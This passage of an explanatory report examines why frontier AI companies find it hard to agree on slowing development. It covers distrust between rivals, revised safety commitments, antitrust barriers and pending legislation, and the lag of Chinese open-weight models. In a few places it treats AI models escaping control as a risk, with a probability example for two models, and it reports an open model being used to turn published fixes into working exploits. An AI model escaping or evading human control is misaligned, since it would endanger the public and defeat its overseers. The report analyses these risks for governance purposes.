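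Small doubts about whether a rival will keep to a deal add up over a long slowdown. If a rival has a 95 percent chance of keeping to the deal each month, its chance of doing so for a year is 54 percent (0.95¹²). The chance that three such rivals all keep to it for a year, if they act independently, is 16 percent.

### "We are more careful than they are"

Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that each frontier company might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. Suppose company A thinks that its own AI would have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, and company B's a 20 percent chance. If A drops out, B wins and the risk is 20 percent. If A stays and has an even chance of winning, the risk is 15 percent, so A believes that it makes the world safer by racing.

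B believes the reverse, and they can't both be right. If the risk is actually 15 percent with either company, neither makes the world safer by staying in the race. Racing also leaves both with less time for testing. If that adds more than 5 percentage points to the risk, A should drop out even if it is the more careful company.

Executives who reason this way needn't be cynical. Safety-minded people tend to join the company they consider most careful. They then see its safety work every day, and probably hear about a rival's mostly when something goes wrong. Staff at several companies can each sincerely believe that their own is the most careful.

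In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no lab paused. Felstead explains that none could be confident the others would follow. Musk signed the letter, although he had incorporated xAI earlier that month.

### How distrust created new competitors

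Several frontier companies exist because their founders didn't trust an earlier one. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They and others founded OpenAI that December. The email later became public through their litigation.

Amodei left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021 with six other former OpenAI researchers. According to Dubach, they reasoned that powerful AI would arrive with or without safety-minded companies at the frontier, so such companies had to be there. Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, started xAI in 2023. Each founder responded to a company he distrusted by starting a competitor.

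In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. OpenAI later said an outside law firm had attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about safety. Even so, rivals had seen that the board, which was supposed to be able to overrule management, could not enforce its decision.

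The board had also offered Amodei the chief executive's job or a merger with Anthropic, and he declined both. Dubach thinks Amodei could not have given up more to show that he was sincere. He did give up a lot, though the job was less attractive than usual because most of the staff were in revolt.

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI has prolonged the oldest of these disputes. Musk donated $38 million to OpenAI in its first years, and he accused Altman and Altman's deputy of secretly shifting it toward making money, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI answered that his donations came without conditions and that it had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. On 18 May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. The jury did not rule on the accusations themselves, as The Decoder (2026) reported, so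 the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its founding promises. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The trial judge suggested that he would find it hard to win because substantial evidence supported the jury's finding that he sued too late, according to Fortune (2026).

Other quarrels have taken place in public rather than in court. In August 2025 Amodei accused Nvidia's Jensen Huang of an "outrageous lie" during a dispute over export controls. In February 2026 Anthropic ran Super Bowl commercials mocking advertisements in chatbots, and Altman called the commercials "clearly dishonest". Later that month the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, which had refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar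 limits. The Pentagon episode probably damaged trust more than the insults did, because a rival gained business when Anthropic kept its limits.

Amodei, Huang, Musk and OpenAI's Brockman signed the White House Accord that September despite these quarrels, but the accord doesn't require any of them to trust another's promises.

### What became of earlier promises

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years. Both the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team, saying it would integrate the research more deeply across the company. People familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received anything close to the promised compute.

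That summer Altman restated the promise as "at least 20%" of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company". OpenAI could meet this more generous-sounding promise by using the computing power for ordinary product safety, such as filters for harmful requests, instead of the research it had originally promised. The original promise was also weak because it covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which became a small part of the total as the company bought more chips.

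Anthropic has a much fuller record because it publishes each version of its Responsible Scaling Policy with a list of changes. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more capable models. It promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models lacked the safeguards required for their level. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy. It has since revised the wording several times, notably in the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the February 2026 rewrite and the July 2026 version.

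| Subject | Wording in 2023 | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing alone | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" | On its recommendations for the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (February 2026) |
| Preparing for the next level | "commit to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" | Such a commitment "would add unnecessary complexity" (March 2025) |
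| Dangerous models at other companies | "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose a catastrophic risk | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" (May 2025) |

The change in the second row mattered in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that Anthropic had not published the detailed tests for signs of ASL-4 that it had promised to have ready by then. Anthropic replied that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, and that its board had to approve any revision. Both points are fair, but the 2023 promise covered the tests as well as the thresholds.

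Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for dropping the promise to pause alone:

- It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. By the time a long biology trial ended, for instance, more powerful models were available.
- The American government had moved slowly on AI safety and now put competitiveness first.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest safeguards by itself. The research organisation RAND says that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

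Anthropic also feared that if a careful company paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Kaplan said in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

Anthropic conceded in the 2026 policy that this situation had not yet arisen, which means it withdrew the promise before having to stop because of it. That is more honest than keeping a promise it expected to break, but a rival could reasonably conclude that Anthropic keeps its commitments only until they look burdensome. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz credits the policy with better safeguards at Anthropic but complains that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

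Anthropic has sometimes behaved better than its written commitments suggest. It dropped the promise in February 2026, but around the same time it withheld Mythos from most customers until it had stronger safeguards. In 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of safety tests three days late. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. A rival could see this as unusual candour or as another case of Anthropic loosening a rule after failing to meet it.

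In 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training. This promise would be fairly easy for an outsider to examine. Anthropic's infrastructure commitments are now so large that its supplier contracts would be better evidence of its ability to pause than another statement of intent.

### Permission to follow a careless rival

Anthropic's 2023 policy already allowed it to loosen its rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, after consulting governments. By May 2025, the company had extended this exception to ordinary competitors. If another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, reasoning that its models would then add little to the total risk. If it did, it would also admit how large the overall risk was and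 press the American government to regulate.

OpenAI adopted a similar clause in April 2025 in response to "shifts in the frontier landscape". The company says in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

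The argument that one more risky model adds little danger is reasonable for some threats, but not for loss of control. If a terrorist can already get help from an unguarded model, a second one may change little. But each company's model could escape separately. If two models each have an independent 5 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is 9.75 percent, nearly twice the risk from one.

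These clauses could also trigger one another, because a company that lowers its safeguards in response to one careless rival gives a third company a reason to lower its own. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far it can lower its safeguards, but companies would still measure themselves against the least careful one.

In 2026 Anthropic added commitments that work in the opposite direction. If it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every rival with a comparable model can make such an argument, it will match them, delaying if necessary. But it doesn't promise to delay if several companies are equally advanced and one of them is careless. Leads are now so short that this may well be the usual situation. By July 2026 Anthropic had added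 that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

### The conditional pledge of June 2026

Anthropic went further in June and applied the same kind of condition to the pace of development. It wrote in *When AI builds itself* that if there were systems for checking that developers around the world had slowed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. This is a prediction about its own behaviour, which is weaker than a promise.

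A joint pause would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same rules, and each would have to be able to check the others. Someone would also have to settle what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic pointed out that the temptation to cheat is enormous, because "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead". It cited the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union as an example of successful verification, but noted that such arrangements took decades to build and that AI developers don't have that long.

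If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each sincerely pledge to slow down once the other two have, all three can keep their word and still never slow down, because each is waiting for the others. To break this deadlock, which can occur in any assurance game, they would have to agree on a date and start together.

The pledge also gives rivals little evidence that Anthropic is sincere, since an insincere company could have made it just as easily. According to Outlook Business, the AI researcher Gary Marcus thought that Anthropic, with its share sale approaching, wanted people to talk about an option it didn't plan to take.

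Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who opposes slowing down, suggested a step that wouldn't depend on rivals. In a post that Willison (2026) reprints, he argued that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier research and give everyone else access to it. He thought the frontier would then stop advancing by definition. That isn't quite right, because a rival could use the model to build a better one. But his rule would have required Anthropic to give something up immediately, which the June pledge did not.

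In November Anthropic adopted a 14-day version of the first half of Howard's rule. It had also brought in embedded evaluators and postponed a training run without waiting for anyone else to do the same. These steps are better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than the pledge, though they are far smaller than the pause the pledge described.

### Small steps, contracts and penalties

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for hostile powers to build trust. One side announces a small concession, carries it out and invites the other to respond. If the other side reciprocates, the first makes a larger concession. In June 1963 President Kennedy declared that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. Within two months the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests, though they had already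 been negotiating for years.

Under Kennedy, the United States stopped testing first and would have resumed if another state did, whereas Anthropic keeps developing until the other companies agree to stop. An AI company following Kennedy's example would slow down a little first and say what would make it speed up again.

The 14-day wait could be a first step of this kind. If OpenAI matched it, both companies could extend it by two weeks at a time towards the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants. If one cheated at any step, the other would lose about two weeks instead of three months.

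Matched steps also build trust. Suppose a company puts the chance that its rival is sincere at 40 percent. A sincere rival would match a step nine times in ten, and an insincere one half the time, because it gives up little by doing so. After one match the estimate rises to 55 percent, and after three to 80 percent. But later steps have to require larger sacrifices, or an insincere company could match all the small ones and cheat when it had more to gain.

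A contract could help with doubts about whether a company will keep its promises, because it still binds the company after its leaders or policies change. Felstead describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has investigated the danger and dealt with it. In one version, each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. The companies would settle in advance what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides, all of which Anthropic left open in June.

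The companies could also deposit money that they would lose if they broke the contract. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, rushing earns a company one point more than being careful, whatever its rival does. If the auditor catches a breach with probability *d*, a penalty of *F* points makes being careful the better choice when *d* · *F* is greater than 1, even for a company that doesn't trust its rival at all. For example, if the auditor catches half of all breaches, the penalty must be more than two points.

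A deposit of a few billion dollars would hardly restrain a company that expected to win a market worth trillions, and a court might take years to enforce the contract. Penalties would therefore work better for short promises that an auditor can check, such as a waiting period, than for an open-ended pause. American companies would also have a legal problem. Felstead warns that a court could treat the commitments, checks and penalties that would make a pause work as proof of an illegal agreement between competitors.

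## Antitrust law and agreements to slow down

Antitrust law, also called competition law, prohibits competitors from cooperating at their customers' expense. Two companies competing on price face a prisoner's dilemma, because each could gain by undercutting the other but both earn more if neither does. They can escape it by agreeing to fix prices. Customers are usually better off when companies don't escape, so the law punishes agreements that would let them. An agreement to slow AI down might benefit the public, but American judges have little room to make an exception for that reason.

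### How the Sherman Act treats agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". A plaintiff has to prove that separate companies made an agreement and that it restrained trade unreasonably, so section 1 doesn't apply to a company that decides on its own to slow down.

Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, weighing how much they harm competition against how much they help it. If two companies pool their laboratories, for example, they compete less in research but may bring out a product that neither could have made alone. A few kinds of agreement, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, are illegal per se (in themselves). Once a plaintiff proves that competitors made such an agreement, the court will not consider their reasons.

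Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se too. If oil producers agree to pump less, the price of oil rises even if they never discuss prices. In an agreed slowdown, direct competitors would promise to develop and release less than they otherwise would. Their customers would wait longer for better models, and the companies would face less pressure to cut the price of existing ones. Felstead warns that a court would hold a joint pause illegal per se if it considered the pause an output restriction.

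A court might not consider an agreement to slow down AI research an output restriction. A company can slow its research and still sell as much access to its existing models as customers want, so the agreement would limit how fast models improve rather than how much companies sell. Judges also tend to reserve per se treatment for practices they know well from earlier cases. In *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), which concerned limits on televised college football, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason even to an output restriction because teams must cooperate to have a league at all, though it still struck down the limits.

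The wording of an agreement also matters. The law firm Holland & Knight points out that a court would view a promise to "collectively slow capability development" very differently from a joint investment in safety research by companies that each set their own timetable.

### Why safety may fail as a defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended a rule in its code of ethics that forbade engineers to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to do cheap, careless work and so endanger the public.

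The Supreme Court did not decide whether this was true. It called the society's defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" and held that courts applying the rule of reason may consider only whether an agreement helps or harms competition. Congress had already decided that competition was good, and only Congress could make exceptions.

AI companies defending a slowdown would make almost the same argument, that competition leads developers to cut corners and endangers the public. They could therefore lose even under the rule of reason. They would do better to argue that their agreement improves competition, for instance because customers can't judge a model's safety without a common test. That argument supports a shared test well but does little to justify a limit on how capable models may become.

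Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause that begins when a model fails a test. An AI catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any sale, but an unsafe bridge also endangers people who never hired the engineer. Although the danger from AI may be far greater, the Court's reasoning did not depend on the size of the danger.

### From shared research to a binding pause

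Most safety cooperation carries much less legal risk than a joint pause. The table covers the forms of cooperation discussed in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026), along with two measures a company can take alone.

| Form of cooperation | Likely legal treatment | What would add risk |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing safety research | No agreement, so outside section 1 | Very little |
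| Sharing incidents, weaknesses and test methods | Rule of reason, usually lawful | Including prices or release dates |
| Testing each other's models | Rule of reason | Access to unreleased models, which reveal a rival's plans |
| Pooling computing power for safety tests | Rule of reason | Limiting how much each company may buy for itself |
| Common safety standards | Rule of reason | Shutting out a rival for no good safety reason |
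| Delaying a model alone | Outside section 1 | Private assurances that rivals will do the same |
| A binding joint pause | Possibly illegal per se | The limit itself is the problem |

Two American laws already protect some cooperation between companies. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss, but it excludes agreements that restrict output. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust law when they exchange information about cyber threats. Congress has extended the 2015 act only until 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, though the House has voted to extend it through 2035.

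Alaga and Schuett describe a pause scheme in which one company's failed test also stops similar work at the others. Their four versions of the scheme differ in what makes the companies stop.

- Public pressure. Each company decides for itself whether to pause. Felstead sees little legal risk here, because the companies have no agreement.
- A pausing agreement. The companies promise one another to pause under set conditions. This carries the most risk, since a court could see it as a plain output restriction.
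- A shared auditor. The companies have separate contracts with one auditor instead of a contract with one another. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.
- A legal duty. The government requires companies to test and pause. A company that obeys a law is not conspiring with anyone.

Separate contracts don't always protect companies from antitrust liability. In the 1990s the retailer Toys "R" Us persuaded several toy makers, one by one, to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs. A federal appeals court upheld a finding that the toy makers had conspired with one another, partly because each had agreed on the condition that its competitors did too. Anthropic put the same kind of condition on its June pledge to slow down. Companies in an assurance game need to know that their competitors will cooperate, but exchanging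 assurances can turn separate decisions into a conspiracy.

The other measures that make a pause reliable also create evidence for an antitrust case. A written commitment gives each company a reason to trust the others, but it also proves that they made an agreement. If they notify one another of failed tests, the notices show that they coordinated their timing. The auditor's records show that they carried out the plan, and a deposit that a company forfeits by cheating shows that they meant the agreement to be binding. A vague understanding would be harder to prove in court, but no company could rely on it.

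Gradual, matched steps come closest to avoiding this conflict. Courts generally let a company copy a rival's actions, provided the two haven't exchanged promises. OpenAI could copy Anthropic's 14-day wait, for example. Anthropic would take a greater risk by announcing that it will wait 28 days if OpenAI does. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which helps enforce competition law, can challenge an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it.

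### Europe leaves more room for public benefits

In a 2021 article on AI and antitrust, Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield assessed proposals for cooperation among AI developers under EU competition law. They found tensions but thought careful design could reduce many of them.

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty forbids agreements that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A joint limit on the capability of AI models would fit the wording of Article 101 at least as well as it fits the American idea of an output restriction.

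But Article 101 permits an agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve production or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to let washing machine makers jointly stop producing and importing their least efficient models. It counted the environmental benefit to society as well as the savings for buyers.

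AI companies could at least make a safety argument under these conditions, which the engineers could not do in the United States. They would still have to show that the pause was necessary and estimate how much it lowered the chance of a disaster. A pause among all the frontier companies might also leave too little competition in research. Since these companies sell their models in Europe, an American waiver alone would not protect them.

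### The argument over a waiver

Amodei asked for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" and OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for one, but they were partly talking about different things. Lehane meant that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could discuss safety, which competitors may generally do if they keep to the subject. Amodei's plan also included agreed limits on the rate of progress, for which legal protection matters much more. Lehane was probably right that the companies could talk without a waiver, and Amodei was probably right to want protection for the limits, but a waiver that covered only "conversations" would not have made an agreement on pace legal.

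Some antitrust experts also thought existing law was sufficient because it already allowed companies to coordinate on preventing catastrophic risks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Several cited an earlier statement by the antitrust authorities that companies may share information about cybersecurity. That statement is a precedent for sharing warnings about a dangerous model, but it gives little guidance on whether companies may agree to stop building one.

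The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked its own panel of experts about this in November. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the authorities, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One thought a standards-setting organisation could deal with safety under current law. Another wanted the government to regulate AI in advance, arguing that developers had shown they lacked the right incentives.

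The panel disagreed about whether courts could already handle agreements to slow down. Several members thought courts could use the rule of reason to separate real safety work from collusion. One objected that courts would then have to weigh competition against other public benefits, which *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* arguably forbids. That objection is hard to answer for an agreement to limit the pace of development, but not for joint testing.

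### Buist v. Anthropic

On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and that this made the plaintiffs' subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent subscribers nationwide and are asking for triple damages and an order to stop the alleged coordination.

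The plaintiffs' evidence is almost entirely public statements and press reports, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). They treat Amodei's essay as an offer, his rivals' replies as acceptance, and Lehane's remark that the companies had been working together for weeks as confirmation. They also cite a July statement about "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* (Tom's Hardware).

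The plaintiffs also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows he knew the plan was legally risky, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows intent. Company lawyers may conclude that even asking for permission is dangerous.

The plaintiffs don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements among the companies control its safety, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is essentially the rule from the engineers' case.

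The plaintiffs' weakest point is their claim that the companies made an agreement. Since 2007 the Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to set out facts that suggest an actual agreement, not just similar behaviour. The public statements contain no agreed rate of progress, length of delay or list of models. Altman promised to bring in embedded evaluators, whose presence alone doesn't slow a company down. Anthropic released a new model four days after the plaintiffs sued, and Google released four that autumn.

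The training delays at OpenAI and Anthropic, and their calls for capability thresholds on the same day in November, are somewhat stronger evidence for the plaintiffs. But each company gave its own reasons for its delay, and companies can respond to the same danger without agreeing to do so. The case is also very new, and the companies can ask the judge to dismiss it before the plaintiffs get access to any internal documents. Antitrust class actions that survive this stage often last for years.

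As a rough example, suppose 50 million people each pay $20 a month, and a court finds that a six-month slowdown made their subscriptions worth 5 percent less. Their loss would be 5 percent of the $6 billion they paid over those months, or $300 million, which the court would triple to $900 million. A plaintiff could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies, but it is less than 1 percent of the $131 billion that Mowshowitz calculates Anthropic had before its listing. A court order to stop coordinating could matter more, because it would end the slowdown.

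### The Banks–Schiff bill

Congress had begun work on an antitrust exemption months before Amodei asked for one. In June, Representative Bob Latta of Ohio offered an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), the House's version of the annual defence bill. It would have let companies exchange information to coordinate delays to AI development if they first notified the Attorney General and the FTC. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, filed a similar amendment to the Senate's version on 13 July, according to the Congressional Record.

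Ten days later they introduced a separate, broader bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which would exempt agreements to delay or limit AI development as well as information sharing. The risks it covers include weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control, and AI that autonomously improves itself in ways that make these dangers substantially more likely.

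Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before starting and describe the risk and the scope of the restriction, but they would not need its approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that reducing the risk was their exclusive purpose, with no more than an "insubstantial part" of the action serving any other purpose. The Attorney General could still ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk.

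This would protect a well-designed pause, but the safeguards against misuse have gaps. The agreements need no end date, and the notices would stay secret, so customers and smaller rivals might not know about a pause. The bill explicitly rules out price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets, but only in connection with sharing information. For agreements to delay, the main protection is the requirement of an exclusive purpose, which could be hard for a company to prove if it also saved billions of dollars by training less.

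The sponsors have presented the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) stresses the theft of American models and does not mention agreements to delay development. Google is the only frontier company among the supporters it quotes. Some of the others may have been thinking only of sharing threat information.

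Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. But on 14 July the Senate failed to get the votes to start debating its version of the bill. Democrats blocked it over military action involving Iran and the level of spending. The Senate had still not begun the debate by early November, so a dispute unrelated to AI was holding up the exemption.

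### Other ways to make cooperation legal

The Justice Department and the FTC could issue guidance without waiting for Congress. They withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024, calling them outdated. Andrew Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, voted against the withdrawal. In 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several contributors asked them to protect safety cooperation among AI companies.

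Restoring the old guidelines would not be enough. Their protection for joint research generally required at least three comparable research efforts outside the collaboration, and a pact among all the frontier companies might leave none. New guidelines could explain when a pause that follows a failed safety test would come under the rule of reason. Courts could ignore the guidelines but would give them some weight.

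Companies with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The process can be fast. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the Justice Department and the FTC promised to answer urgent requests about health cooperation within a week. But a favourable letter would not stop state attorneys general or subscribers from suing.

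A safe harbour, a law that protects conduct if it meets set conditions, would give more legal certainty. Felstead suggests amending the research act to permit output restrictions that demonstrably reduce a specific risk, provided they are temporary and subject to review. Those conditions would fill the main gaps in the Banks–Schiff bill.

The most complete solution is a law requiring companies to stop at certain capability thresholds. It would remove most of the antitrust problem and bind companies that refused to join a voluntary pause. Amodei moved towards this in November when he asked Congress for waiting periods and thresholds. Competitors can legally lobby together for such a law because the Supreme Court has protected joint petitions to the government since 1961.

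Informal government support does not exempt companies from antitrust law. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that federal officials had known of it and tacitly approved. The White House Accord therefore wouldn't protect its signatories if they used their regular meetings to agree to slow AI development.

### Would an exemption protect the largest companies?

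Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He thinks the companies want barriers against new competitors. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August he had called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases as evidence. A slowdown would reduce the frequent releases that he regards as a sign of healthy competition.

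*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected to a few commercially aligned companies writing the rules "behind an antitrust waiver".

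Companies have used safety as a cover before. In the 1980s makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring packed a meeting of a fire-safety association to vote down plastic pipes, and the Supreme Court let a plastic-pipe maker's antitrust case against them stand. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using joint research on pollution controls to delay installing them, and the carmakers settled the case.

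But a voluntary slowdown would not by itself keep newcomers out. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google trained more slowly, Cohere could continue at full speed and catch up. Smaller companies are at risk when the leaders also write standards that everyone must meet, such as audits that only a very large company can afford. Ferguson's suspicion of the two requests together is therefore better founded than a general suspicion of slowing down. Customers could lose either way, because companies that agree to improve their models more slowly have less reason to lower prices.

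A narrow exemption could limit these dangers by covering only a fixed delay, requiring public notice, and leaving the standards to a body that smaller companies and outsiders help run. The Banks–Schiff bill includes none of these conditions.

### Barrier or excuse

Antitrust law explains little of why AI companies don't do more of the easier safety work. They need no antitrust waiver to publish research, report incidents, delay their own models or give evaluators access, and they have done all of these to some extent. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they tested only public ones, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be why. That may be partly right, but METR has since examined the internal models of four companies, which shows that an independent evaluator can do much of this work without rivals seeing one another's plans. Trade secrets are a more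 convincing explanation than antitrust law for the restrictions companies still place on evaluators.

Under current American law, a careful lawyer would probably advise AI companies against signing a binding agreement on the pace of development, and the Trump administration's hostility strengthens the case against it. The companies' antitrust concern is therefore legitimate. But the law doesn't stop them from designing such an agreement, and no frontier company has published a text that they would all sign if it were legal.

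AI companies could start by jointly agreeing to wait 60 days before any of them uses a new model to develop the next. Compliance would be easy to check, and they could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before agreeing to the wait. A refusal would be strong evidence that antitrust law was holding them back, but if the department approved and they still didn't sign, the law would have been an excuse.

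## Competitors outside any agreement: China, open models and national policy

Even if every American frontier company could legally agree to slow down, Chinese developers could continue at full speed. An agreement among some companies achieves less the faster outsiders can catch up. How fast they catch up depends mostly on how far ahead the members are, how quickly the members' ideas and models spread, and how many chips the outsiders can get.

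Some developers outside any agreement release open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and publishing them lets anyone download, run and modify the model. The developer can't take the weights back, and users can remove the safeguards. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, though Amazon also makes one, called Ergo.

### How far behind are they?

The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures how far open models lag behind closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. For each open model, he looks up when a publicly available closed model first reached the same benchmark score. On release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, matched a Claude model that was 64 days old. By 3 December 2026 Kimi was still the best open model, so the gap had grown to 93 days, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*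 Most of the major open models in his data were two to six months behind on release, and Ergo was 175 days behind.

Other estimates are similar or somewhat longer. The research group Epoch AI found an average gap of four months in general capability since January. Mozilla, the nonprofit that makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, estimated 4.4 months, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking ability, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

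The real lead may be longer. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged that Kimi's previous version probably did better on benchmarks than in practical work. He estimated that it was at least four months behind and guessed six, while Raschka's method gives 95 days. These comparisons also leave out unreleased models.

A model can trail the frontier and still be dangerous. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the update. Few people can run the largest open models themselves, since Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 needs at least 64 specialised chips, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could.

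### The gap in computing power

China is much further behind in making chips. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips, limits how many Huawei can produce. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, giving it roughly 200 times as much total computing power. By 2028, Nvidia's memory advantage should shrink to 11 times, but its advantage per gigabyte should grow to nine times, for a total advantage of about 100 times.

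The gap between these two manufacturers is larger than the disadvantage Chinese developers face, because the developers also use Nvidia chips that they have bought, smuggled or rented abroad.

They also have enough chips to train a strong model. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in several laws and proposals, would take about 36 days there if the software ran as well as it does on Nvidia's chips.

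A chip shortage limits the work around the final training run more than the run itself. It restricts how many experiments researchers can run, how many customers a company can serve and how many AI agents it can use for research. If agents come to do more of the research, the shortage will hold Chinese developers back more than it does now.

### How long a slowdown could last

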